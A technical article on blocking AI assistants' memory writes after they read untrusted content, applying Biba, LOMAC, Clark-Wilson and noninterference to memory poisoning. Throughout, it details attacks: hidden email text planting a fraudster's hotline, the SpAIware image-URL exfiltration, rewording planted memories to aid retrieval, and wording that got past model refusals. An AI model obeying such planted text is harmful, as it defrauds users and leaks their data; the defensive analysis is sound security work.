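# Blocking assistant memory writes after exposure to untrusted content

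## How untrusted text gets into an assistant's memory

Blocking memory writes after exposure to untrusted content is a security measure for AI assistants that keep information between conversations. It defends against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false fact or an instruction in a web page, document or email. The assistant stores the planted text while reading that content for its user, then relies on it in a later conversation as though the user had supplied it. The software around the assistant tracks whether a conversation has taken in text that an outsider could have written. Once it has, the software refuses to save anything new, or saves it but marks it as less trusted.

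An assistant's language model retains nothing between conversations. It continues the text it is given, called its context, so a fact about the user can affect its output only if that fact is in the context. A session is one continuous conversation or task that shares a single context. Persistent memory is information that an assistant stores in one session and puts back into the context in later ones. Ordinary software called the harness stores and reinserts this information. The harness also runs the model's tools, which are the functions it uses to search the web or read and send mail. The harness matters for security because it can enforce rules that the model cannot change. An attacker may persuade the model to request a memory write, but the write happens only if the harness carries it out.

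A user asks her assistant to read an email that appears to come from her airline, and to remember the new departure time and her preference for aisle seats. The email also contains white text on a white background, which she can't see but the model can read, with a request to remember a booking hotline. The number belongs to a fraudster, who may have forged the sender's name and copied the airline's real notice, or put the text into a genuine message through a field that outsiders can fill in. The seat preference comes from the user. The departure time and the hotline both come from the email, but she wants only the time stored. A rule based only on origin will have trouble keeping the time while dropping the number.

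### Four memory designs

What happens to the hotline depends on how the assistant stores its memory. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on assistant memory, uses the same email assistant with four memory designs: three that dominate in deployed systems and a plain running history as a baseline.

The easiest kind of memory to picture is an explicit list of short notes, which the model adds to or changes with a tool. The model calls this tool during the conversation, typically after the user says "remember" or "save". At every turn, the harness pastes the whole list into the system prompt, the opening block of the context that contains the developer's instructions. ChatGPT's memory began this way. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of how the feature evolved, describes the "saved memories" of April 2024 as notes that the model wrote only during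 a conversation and only on strong cues. Soon after the launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt. His post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes a tool named "bio" for writing notes and a section at the end of the prompt that held them.

In automatic extraction, a separate process decides what to remember, rather than the main model. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used system of this kind. After each exchange, a separate call to a language model receives the user's message, the assistant's reply, a summary of the conversation and its most recent messages, and returns candidate facts. For each candidate, the harness looks up the most similar stored facts (ten in the paper's experiments). A model then picks one of four operations: add the new fact, update an old one, delete an old one that the new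 fact contradicts, or do nothing. All of this happens without anyone asking the assistant to remember something. In principle, an attacker could also exploit the deletion step to displace a correct hotline with a false one.

The harness retrieves entries from Mem0 by similarity search. It turns each fact and the user's latest message into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. Das and colleagues had it fetch the ten facts closest to the message at each turn.

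Retrieval over past conversations works on the same principle but skips the extraction. In the benchmark's version, the harness cuts the transcript into pieces of 512 characters and stores them all, without using a model to select them. It then adds the eight pieces closest to the user's current message to the model's context. A long running history has no separate store. The conversation stays in the context window, and the oldest text drops out when the window fills up.

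| Design | How the false hotline gets in | When it comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | The model follows the hidden line and calls the memory tool | In every later session |
| Automatic extraction | The assistant's reply repeats the number, and the extracting model takes it for a fact | When the user's message resembles the stored fact |
| Retrieval over past conversations | The harness files the transcript, with whatever it holds of the email | When the user's message resembles the stored piece |
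| Running history | The assistant opens the email | At every turn, until the text drops out of the window |

The explicit list is the only design in which the model has to obey an instruction at the moment the number is stored. In the other designs, the number can get into memory while the assistant does exactly what the user asked.

Products have moved away from explicit lists of saved memories. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that writes memories from the chat history, and in 2026 it rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around a stronger version of that process. *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, lists saved memories and past chats among the sources, along with content from connected apps such as Gmail on some plans and in some regions. When Gmail is a source, an email can shape a later answer even if nobody asked ChatGPT to remember it.

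### Indirect prompt injection

A model can act on a line in somebody else's email because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email all reach it as text in one context, and nothing in that format reliably separates instructions it should follow from text it should only read. Prompt injection exploits this by inserting text that overrides the intended instructions. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content the assistant will read, without ever talking to the assistant, and the model follows them as if the user had given them.

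Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once a model can fetch outside text, the line between data and instructions blurs, and processing a fetched page comes close to running a stranger's code. The delivery routes they listed still cover most of what attackers try: public pages pushed up the search rankings, emails sent to the victim, snippets that users copy and paste themselves, and text inside images. They found that instructions on a web page worked on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser even when the user could not see them. They also noted that an injection could outlast its session if the model copied it into memory.

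Das and colleagues call the weakness a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked by an outsider into using it on the outsider's behalf. In the airline case, the fraudster lacks permission to write to the user's memory, so he uses the hidden line to trick the assistant, which has permission, into doing it for him.

### Storage, retrieval, use

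Memory poisoning works only if the attacker's text gets into storage, comes back in a later session, and changes how the assistant acts or answers.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write this down compactly. Let *M* be the memory and *U* the user's input, made up of a question *q* and a document *d*. A writing mechanism *W* (the model with its memory tool, or a separate extractor) turns the old memory into a new one:

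*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

In a later session with a new input *U′*, a retrieval mechanism *R* selects entries and the model *G* produces the answer:

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*))

An attack with a false memory *m* succeeds only if *W* writes *m*, *R* then selects it, and *y* follows it where the user would have wanted something else. The chance of success is the chance of storage, times the chance of retrieval given storage, times the chance of use given retrieval, so the attack fails if any of the three is zero.

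The attacker plants *m* inside a wrapper, which is text designed to get the assistant to save *m*. The wrapper can stay behind in the email, so the saved entry may be a statement such as "the airline's booking hotline is" followed by a number, with no instructions in it. The entry then looks like an ordinary note to any person or program that inspects it later.

Similarity search leaves most memories unretrieved most of the time, but it offers little protection when a conversation turns to the subject of a planted one. Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often planted memories came back when a separate model chose which ones to retrieve. They returned in 90 to 98% of later sessions on a related subject and in 3 to 18% of sessions on other subjects. The fraudster needs his hotline retrieved only when the airline passenger wants to rebook a flight, which is when the search is most likely to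 find it. He can also improve his odds without access to the victim's memory. The same researchers had a model reword each false memory to match a list of likely questions as closely as possible.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which treats prompt injections as a form of malware, distinguishes between instructions in an outside store, such as an inbox or a calendar, and instructions in an internal memory that is always loaded. The first kind come back only if a search happens to fetch them, while the second come back every time. An explicit list is always loaded, which is as convenient for an attacker as it is for the user.

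The final step can be an answer or an action. In examples from Pulipaka and colleagues, a memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink biases later shopping advice, and a memory that she always wants exported files uploaded to a particular outside address causes the assistant to leak them. Planted entries worked best when they resembled useful background, like a preference or a standing requirement, because the model could follow them and still appear to be serving the request. Das and colleagues tested only actions, counting an attack as successful when the assistant mailed the user's private details to the attacker. With no defence in place, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of trials on one of their two main models.

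The false hotline can work without any action by the assistant beyond including it in an answer, because the user makes the call herself. A defence that guards only the outgoing tools would not stop this, which is a good argument for blocking the entry before it is written to memory.

### What persistence adds

An ordinary injection disappears with the session's context, so the attacker has to get the victim to read planted text again. An entry stored in memory remains available in later sessions. Das and colleagues had their assistant read one malicious email, ran up to a hundred harmless sessions, and only then raised the sensitive topic meant to trigger the attack. They saw no steady decline in the attack's success as the number of sessions grew.

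Saving the hotline to memory also hides where it came from. While the assistant reads the airline's email, the hotline is visibly part of that email, and developers can train a model to be wary of text that arrives through a tool. In the next session the email is gone, and the hotline appears as part of the assistant's own context, often inside the system prompt, next to the user's real preferences. Das and colleagues point out that models trust the system prompt highly, so the entry bypasses defences designed for tool output and even benefits from the training behind those defences.

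Cleaning up is also harder. A user who suspects the airline's email might delete the whole conversation, but according to OpenAI's help page, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. If the memory is a searchable store of transcript pieces, she may have no list to look through. Pulipaka and colleagues note that in systems that consolidate memories in the background, the outside text has already gone in by the time the consolidation runs, so a check during the conversation comes too early to show what the assistant will keep.

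### SpAIware

Rehberger showed all of this on ChatGPT in 2024. His early tests, in the weeks after its memory feature appeared, covered only storage. A Google document that the user mentioned in a chat could cause ChatGPT to store new memories, dozens at a time, and so could an uploaded image. Doing this through a web page took more effort. He reported the problem in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report because it considered the problem a model safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

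Rehberger then combined it with an older flaw, which he had reported in April 2023. Chat applications display web images by requesting them from a server. If an injected instruction gets the model to include an image whose address contains the user's words, the request sends those words to whoever runs the server. In December 2023, OpenAI partly fixed the flaw by checking whether an address was safe to display, but the check ran in the application on the user's device and protected only the web version. The macOS application was released without it.

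Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the combined attack. The user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page or document. Instructions in it get ChatGPT to save a memory telling it to add an image, which can be invisible, to every reply, with the latest messages in the image's address. Each new conversation loads the memory, so everything the user types and everything ChatGPT answers from then on goes to the attacker's server. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) also describes a poisoned memory that kept fetching new instructions from a central server.

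In September 2024, OpenAI fixed the macOS application to block this way of sending data out, but Rehberger stated that a website or document could still invoke the memory tool and store any text. In terms of the three steps, OpenAI had blocked one form of use and left storage open, so the fix would not have affected a false hotline stored in memory.

This was one researcher's somewhat unstable proof of concept. The original text stopped working in July, and he had to find a way around whatever had changed. It shows that the attack was possible against a mass-market product, but not how often anyone used it. In Embrace The Red's *Windsurf*, Rehberger later reported the same weakness in a coding assistant whose memory tool ran without asking the user. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, described a shared file that planted a task in ChatGPT's memory for the assistant to carry out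 before answering any question. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite industry reports of planted product recommendations.

### Labels, sources and sinks

Defences based on origin classify text or images as *untrusted content* if someone other than the user or the developer could have written or altered them. An airline's email is therefore untrusted even if nobody has tampered with it.

An *integrity label* is a mark the harness keeps on a piece of data to record how far it can be trusted. Das and colleagues use the simplest scheme, with two labels, tainted and untainted. Untrusted content gets the low-integrity label, *tainted*, and so does anything derived from it. Since the airline's email is tainted, a summary of it is too.

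A *source* is a point where tainted data comes in, and a *sink* is a point where such data could do harm. In the benchmark's email assistant, the sources are the tools that read and search the inbox, and the sinks are the tools that send, reply to and forward emails. To protect the memory itself, a designer has to treat the memory write as a sink too.

*Endorsement* is a deliberate, recorded decision to mark a piece of untrusted data as trusted. If the harness shows the user the new departure time and she confirms it, the time can go into memory on her authority.

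### Rules about origin and filters on content

In early tests, Rehberger tried to plant a memory through ChatGPT's browsing tool, but the model read his page and declined to call the memory tool. He first suspected a hard control that stops tool calls once untrusted data has entered the chat, but further testing ruled that out. Asking for an image first and a memory second worked a few times, as did an instruction that waited for a later turn of the conversation. The refusals came from the model's own handling of the text, and clever wording could get past it. He advised developers to build the control he had expected to find, so that tools are not invoked automatically once untrusted data is in the chat.

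Blocking memory writes after exposure to untrusted content is a rule based on the text's origin. The harness has to track whether the session has read a web page, but it doesn't have to interpret the page. A content filter instead estimates whether the text looks malicious. The filter may be a separate scanner or a warning in the system prompt that leaves the judgement to the assistant's own model.

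Filters can block many attacks on assistants that write their own memories. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues on Kimi-K2.6, automatically optimised warnings in the system prompt cut the share of attempts that planted a false preference or belief from 95% to 6.2%, without interfering with ordinary requests to remember things. When the attacker could tune the text against the warnings, the share rose back to 64.6%. Another defence they tested wrapped outside documents in tags and told the model to form no memories from anything inside them. With this defence, attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on GPT-5.5, 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 69.6% on GPT-5.4. The tags record where text came from, but the defence still depends on the model following the instruction, and some models do so more reliably than others. Scanners looked more promising, and the best one scored above 0.96 at locating the planted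 text inside a document.

In the airline case, a scanner of that kind could remove the hidden line and still let the assistant store the departure time. It would have difficulty if the fraudster left out the white type and the request to remember, and simply listed his number at the foot of the message, where an airline would list its own. Nothing in that line looks malicious, and the scanner could identify the number as false only if it had the airline's real number to compare it with. An origin rule would block the false number regardless of the wording, provided that the harness has marked the inbox as untrusted, but it would also block the departure time for the same reason.

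## The Biba and low-water-mark integrity models

Deciding by origin is an idea from the 1970s. Kenneth Biba worked out its main versions in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted a shared computer it could trust with classified information. Earlier models for that project covered secrecy, or who may read what. Biba asked who may change what, and found that this needs separate labels. His example was a database of interstate transport routes, whose access rules can't be expressed by a single secrecy level. Everyone should be able to read it because many programs use it for ordinary purposes, but almost nobody should be able to alter it because military logistics depend on it in an emergency.

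Biba also distinguished direct sabotage from indirect sabotage, comparing the first to a knife and the second to poison hidden in food. In a direct attack, a hostile program writes into protected data. In an indirect attack, such as memory poisoning, the attacker leaves bad data or code where a trusted program will pick it up, and the trusted program then does the damage.

### Subjects, objects and levels

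Biba's model has subjects, which process information, such as running programs, and objects, which store it, such as files. A function *i* gives every subject and object an integrity level. An object's level reflects how much harm sabotaging it could do, and a subject's level reflects how much its user can be trusted and what its task requires. Subjects can read objects, write to them, and invoke other subjects.

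The levels are ordered. In the military version the order is only partial, because each level combines a class such as "secret" with a set of areas such as logistics or budgeting, and two levels with different areas may not be comparable. An assistant can use just two levels, high and low.

For an assistant, the subject is the session, and its integrity level is that of its context, since any text in the context can affect what the model writes next. The objects are whatever the session reads or writes. The user's messages and her existing memory entries have high integrity, and the airline's email has low integrity. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies Biba to assistants with tools in much the same way. When the model reads untrusted data, its effective integrity drops, and it can no longer authorise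 a high-integrity action. A memory write can reasonably be counted as such an action, because later sessions will rely on the entry.

### Biba's policies

Under *strict integrity*, levels never change, and two conditions govern access by a subject *s* to an object *o*:

*s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)

*s* may write *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

Textbooks shorten Biba's rules to "no read down, no write up". They reverse the directions of the military secrecy rules. A program can't read anything less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

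The *low-water mark for subjects* keeps the condition on writing but lets every read go ahead. The reader pays for it with its own level, which becomes

*i′*(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

A subject's level is always the lowest of its starting level and the levels of everything it has read, so it can fall but never rise.

Biba proved the same theorem for both policies. Suppose information travels along a chain, in which subject *s*₁ reads object *o*₁ and writes *o*₂, then *s*₂ reads *o*₂ and writes *o*₃, and so on. At each link,

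*i*(*o*ₖ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*s*ₖ) ≤ *i*(*o*ₖ)

The left inequality is the condition on writing. The right one is the condition on reading under strict integrity, and under the low-water mark it results from lowering the subject's level. Together they give *i*(*o*ₙ₊₁) ≤ *i*(*o*₁), so the last object in the chain can't have a higher level than the first. For an assistant, the chain might run from the email through a session into a memory entry, then through a later session into a second entry. If the harness keeps a label at every step, the hotline can't reach a high-integrity entry, however often a model rewords it.

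The *low-water mark for objects* drops the condition on writing as well. Reading lowers the subject as before, and writing lowers the object:

*i′*(*o*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*))

MITRE thought this poorly suited to a computer system. It doesn't prevent an improper change, only reveals it afterwards, and careless behaviour eventually lowers every subject and object to the lowest level in use. The report also describes an audit version, in which the system calculates these values as "corruption levels" but enforces nothing. An administrator can only find out afterwards which data may be contaminated.

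The *ring policy*, named after a hardware protection mechanism in the Multics operating system, fixes all integrity levels and restricts only writing. A subject may read anything, but it may write only to objects at or below its own level.

Biba treated invocation as a form of writing, because calling a program changes what it does next. Under the strict integrity, ring, and subject low-water-mark policies, *s*₁ may invoke *s*₂ only if *i*(*s*₂) ≤ *i*(*s*₁). A session that has read the email therefore can't have a clean helper that can write high-integrity entries save the hotline. Automatic extraction raises the same issue, because the extracting model is a second subject. Under the low-water mark, its integrity level falls to low as soon as it reads a transcript containing the email.

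### The airline email under each policy

Suppose that the session starts high, all of the user's memory is high, and the assistant opens the email before it saves anything.

| Policy | Reading the email | Writing to memory afterwards | New entries at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Refused, and the session stays high | Allowed | Seat preference, high |
| Low-water mark for subjects | Allowed, and the session falls to low | Refused | None |
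| Low-water mark for objects | Allowed, and the session falls to low | Allowed, but the entry becomes low | Seat preference, departure time and hotline, all low |
| Ring policy | Allowed, and the session stays high | Allowed | Seat preference, departure time and hotline, all high |

The user wanted the preference and the time saved without the hotline, but no row in the table shows that result. The models assign levels to whole sessions and whole emails, so the time and the hotline are always saved or blocked together.

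The memory write block combines the low-water mark for subjects with the condition on writing, and applies them to a memory in which every entry is high. It blocks even the seat preference that the user typed herself, because the session had fallen to low by the time the assistant tried to save it. If the harness had saved the preference before opening the email, the entry would have been stored at the high level and stayed there.

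Saving the entry but marking it as less trusted corresponds to lowering the object. This can lose information that blocking the write would keep. Suppose the user stored the airline's real hotline last year, and the assistant treats the number in the email as an update. Under the low-water mark for objects, the harness correctly marks the entry low, but it overwrites the real number. A harness can avoid this by leaving the old entry alone and creating a new one at the low level. Even the low-water mark for subjects permits that, since a low session may write low objects.

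If the assistant loads all its memories into every session, a single low-integrity entry lowers each new session's integrity level before the user has typed anything, and a strict write block would then refuse every later memory. MITRE warned about this downward drift. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for labelled assistant memory, not yet implemented, that likewise gives derived memory the lowest authority among its inputs. The paper identifies this rule as Biba's low-water mark.

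### Why the ring policy fails for a language model

An assistant that reads web pages and then saves whatever its model selects in effect follows Biba's ring policy, because it can read anything and still write to trusted memory.

The policy can work for conventional software. MITRE made the reading program responsible for validating what it reads, and wanted some form of program verification to confirm that it does. The kernel, the small core of an operating system that enforces the access rules, is a good example. When an untrusted program passes arguments to a kernel function, the kernel copies each argument into protected storage, so that the program can't change it after the check, and then checks the value against the kernel's specification. Because the specification defines exactly which values are acceptable, a programmer can try to prove that no other value is accepted.

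An email has no such specification. The assistant has to read it to find the departure time, which also exposes the model to the hidden line. Pulipaka and colleagues found that warnings protect some models far better than others. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. In coding environments, an attacker who adapted to the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may well do better, but the ring policy needs a reader that never fails, and the fraudster can send as many emails as he likes.

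A failure would also be hard to find later, because the harness would store the hotline at the high level, with no label to set it apart.

### LOMAC and self-revocation

MITRE recommended strict integrity for the Air Force's machine. It found that the low-water mark gave similar protection but worked badly in practice, because a program could inadvertently "sabotage" its own work. After a single read of low-integrity data, a program could lose permission to write the files it needed, and the only way to recover was to restart it, which for an assistant would mean starting a new session.

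Two decades later, Timothy Fraser made the opposite choice in *LOMAC* (2000), which presented an add-on for the Linux kernel that enforces the low-water mark on ordinary programs. In *LWM* (2000), a post to a mailing list for operating system developers, he explained that he had put compatibility ahead of quality of protection. Under strict policies, someone must decide in advance which level each program should run at, whereas the low-water mark sets the level as the program runs.

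The system uses two levels. According to Fraser's 2001 paper, also titled *LOMAC*, the high level contains system programs and configuration files, and the low level contains users' files, downloads and anything connected to the network. A file's level never changes. A process, which is a running program, starts at the level of the process that created it and falls to low the first time it reads a low file or receives data from the network. From then on it can't alter high files or send signals to high processes. Fraser acknowledges that LOMAC can't distinguish a program that has read low data and still works properly from one that an attacker has taken over, so it demotes both. The memory write block likewise treats a session that has read an honest airline notice the same as one that has followed the fraudster's instructions.

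Early prototypes ran into the problem that MITRE had foreseen. Linux users often connect two programs with a pipe, so that the output of one becomes the input of the other. Fraser would list the running processes with `ps` and pipe the list to `less` to page through it. Both programs and the pipe started at high integrity. `ps` then read some low-integrity system information, dropped to low integrity, and could no longer write to the pipe, so `less` showed an empty screen with no explanation.

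In *self-revocation*, a subject loses access to its own files or channels because of something it has read. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, name it as a drawback of the low-water mark, which is otherwise easier to use than fixed labels. Programs handle it badly because programmers never expected a permission to disappear partway through a task. An assistant could fail in a similarly confusing way if it told a user it would remember her seat preference, then opened an email and had the memory write refused.

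Fraser first treated all the processes in one job as a single subject. When `ps` drops to low integrity, `less` drops with it, so the data can pass between them. This worked for commands that users typed but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs, and he later tried giving the pipes their own levels. Under both schemes, low-integrity data passing through a pipe still lowers the program that reads it. Similarly, if an assistant sends a helper model to read the inbox and the helper returns its findings as text, the main session becomes as tainted as the helper.

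*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, a Linux module from the Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University, makes the failure happen earlier. It tracks actual information flows and refuses to open a low-integrity file if reading it would later make a program lose access it still needs. Programs can generally handle a file that won't open, but few can recover from a write that fails in the middle of their work. In the airline case, the harness would detect that the user had asked for something to be remembered and would hold back the email until the preference was saved.

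LOMAC also needed outright exceptions. It has a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes:

- `pump`, which takes network settings from a remote server and writes them into local configuration files. Fraser points out that this is almost exactly the behaviour LOMAC exists to prevent.
- `syslogd`, which copies messages from low processes into the high system log.
- `sshd`, which lets administrators log in over the network and work at the high level.
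- `lup`, which an administrator runs to copy a low file, such as a downloaded update, into the high part of the system, presumably after checking it by hand.

LOMAC could not stop the damage if an attacker took over one of these programs while it ran at the high level. A process could also bypass LOMAC by mapping a file into its working memory and changing it there, because LOMAC checked only the system's read and write calls. A memory write block would have a similar gap if it covered the tool that the model calls but not a background process that extracts memories from the transcript.

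Fraser's limited evidence suggests that most users would hardly have noticed LOMAC. He once reinstalled it on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell him, and it ran for 11 days before the subject came up in conversation. But that was one lightly used machine, and Fraser says that nobody had done a formal usability study. Users would probably notice similar blocking more in an assistant. LOMAC's two levels roughly match the existing Linux separation between the administrator's files and everyone else's, so it mostly blocked actions that Linux would have blocked anyway. Assistants have no similar separation between reading an email and saving a memory, and a user may ask for both in one sentence, as the airline passenger did.

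Later designs tried to limit how far taint spreads. Shan (2016), in *Suspicious-Taint-Based Access Control for Protecting OS from Network Attacks*, describes a Linux kernel that taints processes which use unprotected network connections and bars them from writing to protected files. He argues that if taint followed every flow of information, a very large number of processes and files would end up tainted, and an intruder could overload the system by spreading taint on purpose. In his system, tainted processes therefore pass their taint to executable files and to other processes, but not to ordinary data files. This exemption depends on programs treating their data as data rather than as instructions. A plain text file can redirect a language model much as a new program would, so an assistant that exempted text from taint would remain open to attacks carried in text.

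### Clark and Wilson's certified transactions

LOMAC's trusted programs read low-integrity data and write high-integrity data, which the conditions on reading and writing forbid. Any system that takes in useful information from outside needs some such path. A bank has to accept deposit slips that customers fill in, and the airline passenger wants the assistant to remember the new departure time. A model made only of levels cannot express this, so the upward path has to be an exception, and the model has no rule for deciding which programs should get one.

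David Clark and David Wilson supplied that missing part in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They started from commercial practice, where a company protects its accounts by controlling which procedures may change them and by requiring more than one person to complete a transaction. They call the data to be protected *constrained data items* and all other data, including user input, *unconstrained data items*. Only a *transformation procedure* may change constrained data. Someone must certify that each procedure takes the data from one valid state to another, and separate *integrity verification procedures* check that the data is valid. The system enforces a list of which user may run which procedure on which data. Every procedure must log enough for an auditor to reconstruct what it did, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

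One of their rules covers how data can move from lower to higher integrity. A procedure that takes unconstrained data as input must, for every possible value, either perform a valid transformation or reject the input and do nothing.

In the airline case, the email is unconstrained and the memory entries are constrained. A procedure might accept a single time of day, check that the user already has a booking for that flight, ask her to confirm the new time, write the entry and log the source. A reviewer could plausibly certify this procedure, because the set of possible inputs is small and each one leads to a well-formed entry. A procedure that accepts any sentence the model selects for storage is much harder to certify "for every possible value", because nobody can list all the sentences an attacker might write, and the language model that would have to check them can itself be manipulated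 by them.

A certified time can still be false, because the check covers only its format and the fraudster could put a wrong time in his email. The problem of endorsement is deciding who may raise an entry's integrity, and on what evidence.

### Noninterference

Biba's conditions govern individual reads and writes, while *noninterference* describes the result that such rules are meant to achieve. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Under their definition, one group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. They were mainly concerned with secrecy, but the definition also works for integrity if the first group is untrusted sources and what the second group sees is replaced by trusted data.

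For an assistant, let *t* stand for everything trusted that goes into a session: the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the high memory entries at the start. Let *u* stand for everything untrusted, and let *M*ʜ(*t*, *u*) be the high entries in memory when the session ends. Memory satisfies noninterference if

*M*ʜ(*t*, *u*) = *M*ʜ(*t*, *u′*) for all *t*, *u* and *u′*

In words, the trusted memory would be the same whatever the email contained. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so strictly the two sides should have the same probability distribution.

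The memory write block can meet this standard. Until the session first reads something untrusted, its context holds only trusted text, so every memory write and the decision to open the inbox depend on *t* alone. After that, the block prevents any further writes. This argument holds only if the harness lowers the session whenever the model calls the inbox tool, regardless of what the tool returns. If an empty search result left the session high, the fraudster could stop the seat preference from being saved by sending any message at all. Noninterference would then fail because his message would have changed the trusted memory, even though he had planted nothing in it.

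The ring policy fails outright because the fake hotline becomes a high entry. Lowering objects also fails if a tainted session may overwrite a high entry, because the real hotline then disappears from trusted memory. If tainted sessions may only add new low entries, the high ones stay unchanged, but the low ones count as untrusted input to any later session that loads them.

The equation also holds the user's messages fixed. If the assistant shows her the false hotline number and she types it back with a request to remember it, the equation treats her message as trusted, even though the number came from the fraudster.

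Full noninterference rules out saving the departure time from the email as a trusted entry, because the entry would depend on untrusted text. A designer who wants that entry must relax noninterference and can choose only how far. A procedure that accepts one time of day, to the minute, lets the sender choose among 1,440 values, while a free-text note lets the sender write anything.

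## Deciding which content counts as untrusted

Noninterference divides everything that enters a session into trusted text *t* and untrusted text *u*, and the result depends on that division being correct. Biba could rely on the Air Force, which already classified its files and vetted its staff. An assistant takes in text from keyboards, clipboards, inboxes and search engines that nobody has classified, so the harness has to choose an integrity label for each piece as it comes in.

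### Labels from the channel

The label should depend only on the channel, which is the route by which data reached the harness, such as a typed message, an uploaded file or the inbox tool. It should not depend on the wording, because the attacker chooses that. If the harness trusted any email signed with the account owner's name, an attacker would sign with that name.

*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests a memory system that assigns authority to each sentence based on the channel it came through. The researchers rewrote every attack in a benchmark so that the planted text either carried the account owner's signature or asked the assistant to remember it. The fake request to remember was more effective. On GPT-4o-mini, it raised the share of successful attacks from 49.8% to 63.4% with no defence, and from 6.2% to 7.6% with SAFE-Mem in place. No rewrite gave a stored claim more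 authority than outside text normally gets under SAFE-Mem.

A harness has to label content with its origin on arrival, before any model summarises it, because the wording of a stored memory often no longer shows where it came from. In one example from Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, a web page tells the assistant to resume a certain workflow, and the model that writes the memory stores this as "user workflow memory". This is laundering, the loss of an untrusted origin when content is rewritten, summarised or passed through a trusted tool. They also tested a check that works out the origin later from the wording. Its strict version refused every legitimate action, and its permissive version let through 98.4% of the attacks. Filtering the rewritten memories for remaining signs of their origin did not change the attack success rate in any of the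 four settings they tried.

### The assumption behind every guarantee

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) assumes an "origin-labeling oracle", meaning that the harness knows the true channel of everything it stores and the attacker can't forge this record. All of the paper's guarantees depend on this assumption. The proofs in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also depend on it, as do the systems built by Xu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

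Louck also tested the defence with only the label removed. Averaged over eight language models, attacks then succeeded 44% of the time when the planted instructions were blatant and 28% when they were disguised, the same rates as with no defence.

Part of the assumption has to be met through engineering. Louck suggests connections in which both sides prove their identity, access tokens that work for only one service, and signed tool responses. PerMIT needs an input path that reliably separates typed text from pasted text and tool output.

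Choosing which channels to trust is a policy decision that no proof covers. A harness may correctly record that a sentence came from the calendar, yet store it as trusted even though a stranger wrote it, because the harness's designer put the calendar on the trusted list.

A correct label also doesn't show that the content is true. Jiang and colleagues state that trust in PerMIT concerns origin and authorisation, not factual correctness. If the airline passenger mistypes her departure time, the harness will correctly follow its rules and store the wrong time as trusted.

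### A six-level order and a stricter line

Xu and colleagues' Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF) is a layer of software between an assistant and its memory and tools. It sorts data into six levels by origin. The airline examples below show where each kind of data would probably fall.

| PPMF level, lowest first | What gets it | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Data with no record of its origin | An old memory saved before the harness kept labels |
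| External | Web pages, emails and other outside text | The departure time and the hotline |
| Trusted tool | Output of an authenticated tool that has taken in nothing less trusted | A booking lookup that returns only the airline's own data |
| User history | What the user has said or done | The seat preference |
| User confirmed | Data that the user approved through the interface | The departure time, once she approves it |
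| System | The platform itself | The developer's instructions |

The levels are ranked in a single order, so the harness can always pick the lowest of several, as the low-water mark requires. PPMF does this for each claim inside a memory, giving it no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Only an event that the platform records, such as the user pressing a confirmation button, can raise the level, so the words "user-confirmed" inside a stored note have no effect.

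PerMIT uses a much simpler rule. It treats as trusted only what the user typed and the exact values she confirmed on a dedicated screen. Pasted text, external files and every tool output are untrusted, including error messages and status reports from tools the developer wrote. The designer avoids most of the difficult decisions about channels, but the user has more to confirm. With PPMF, the designer has to place each channel on the scale, but the system can treat a preference the user once mentioned differently from a payment she approved.

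### Text that reaches the assistant through the user

**Typed text** deserves the most trust because outsiders can't enter it directly. The user may still be retyping somebody else's words, which attackers can exploit. An assistant may also have several users. Li and colleagues tested an assistant for patient records whose users share one memory. An attacker with an ordinary account asked questions that planted faulty reasoning in that memory, so that a colleague's question about one patient led to another patient's record. Checking only whether a user wrote the planted text would not have blocked it. SAFE-Mem gives a user's words full authority, but applies them only to that user. This limit reduced the share of attacks that ran a lookup on the wrong patient from 44.4% to zero.

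**Pasted text** is harder to classify. The user put it in her message on purpose, and it may well be her own writing, in which case treating it as untrusted would make her confirm her own words. But people paste to avoid reading and retyping, so a long selection can include lines they never noticed. PerMIT keeps pasted text away from the model that plans and calls tools until the user confirms it. The PPMF order has no level for pasted text, so a designer would have to choose between "user history" and "external".

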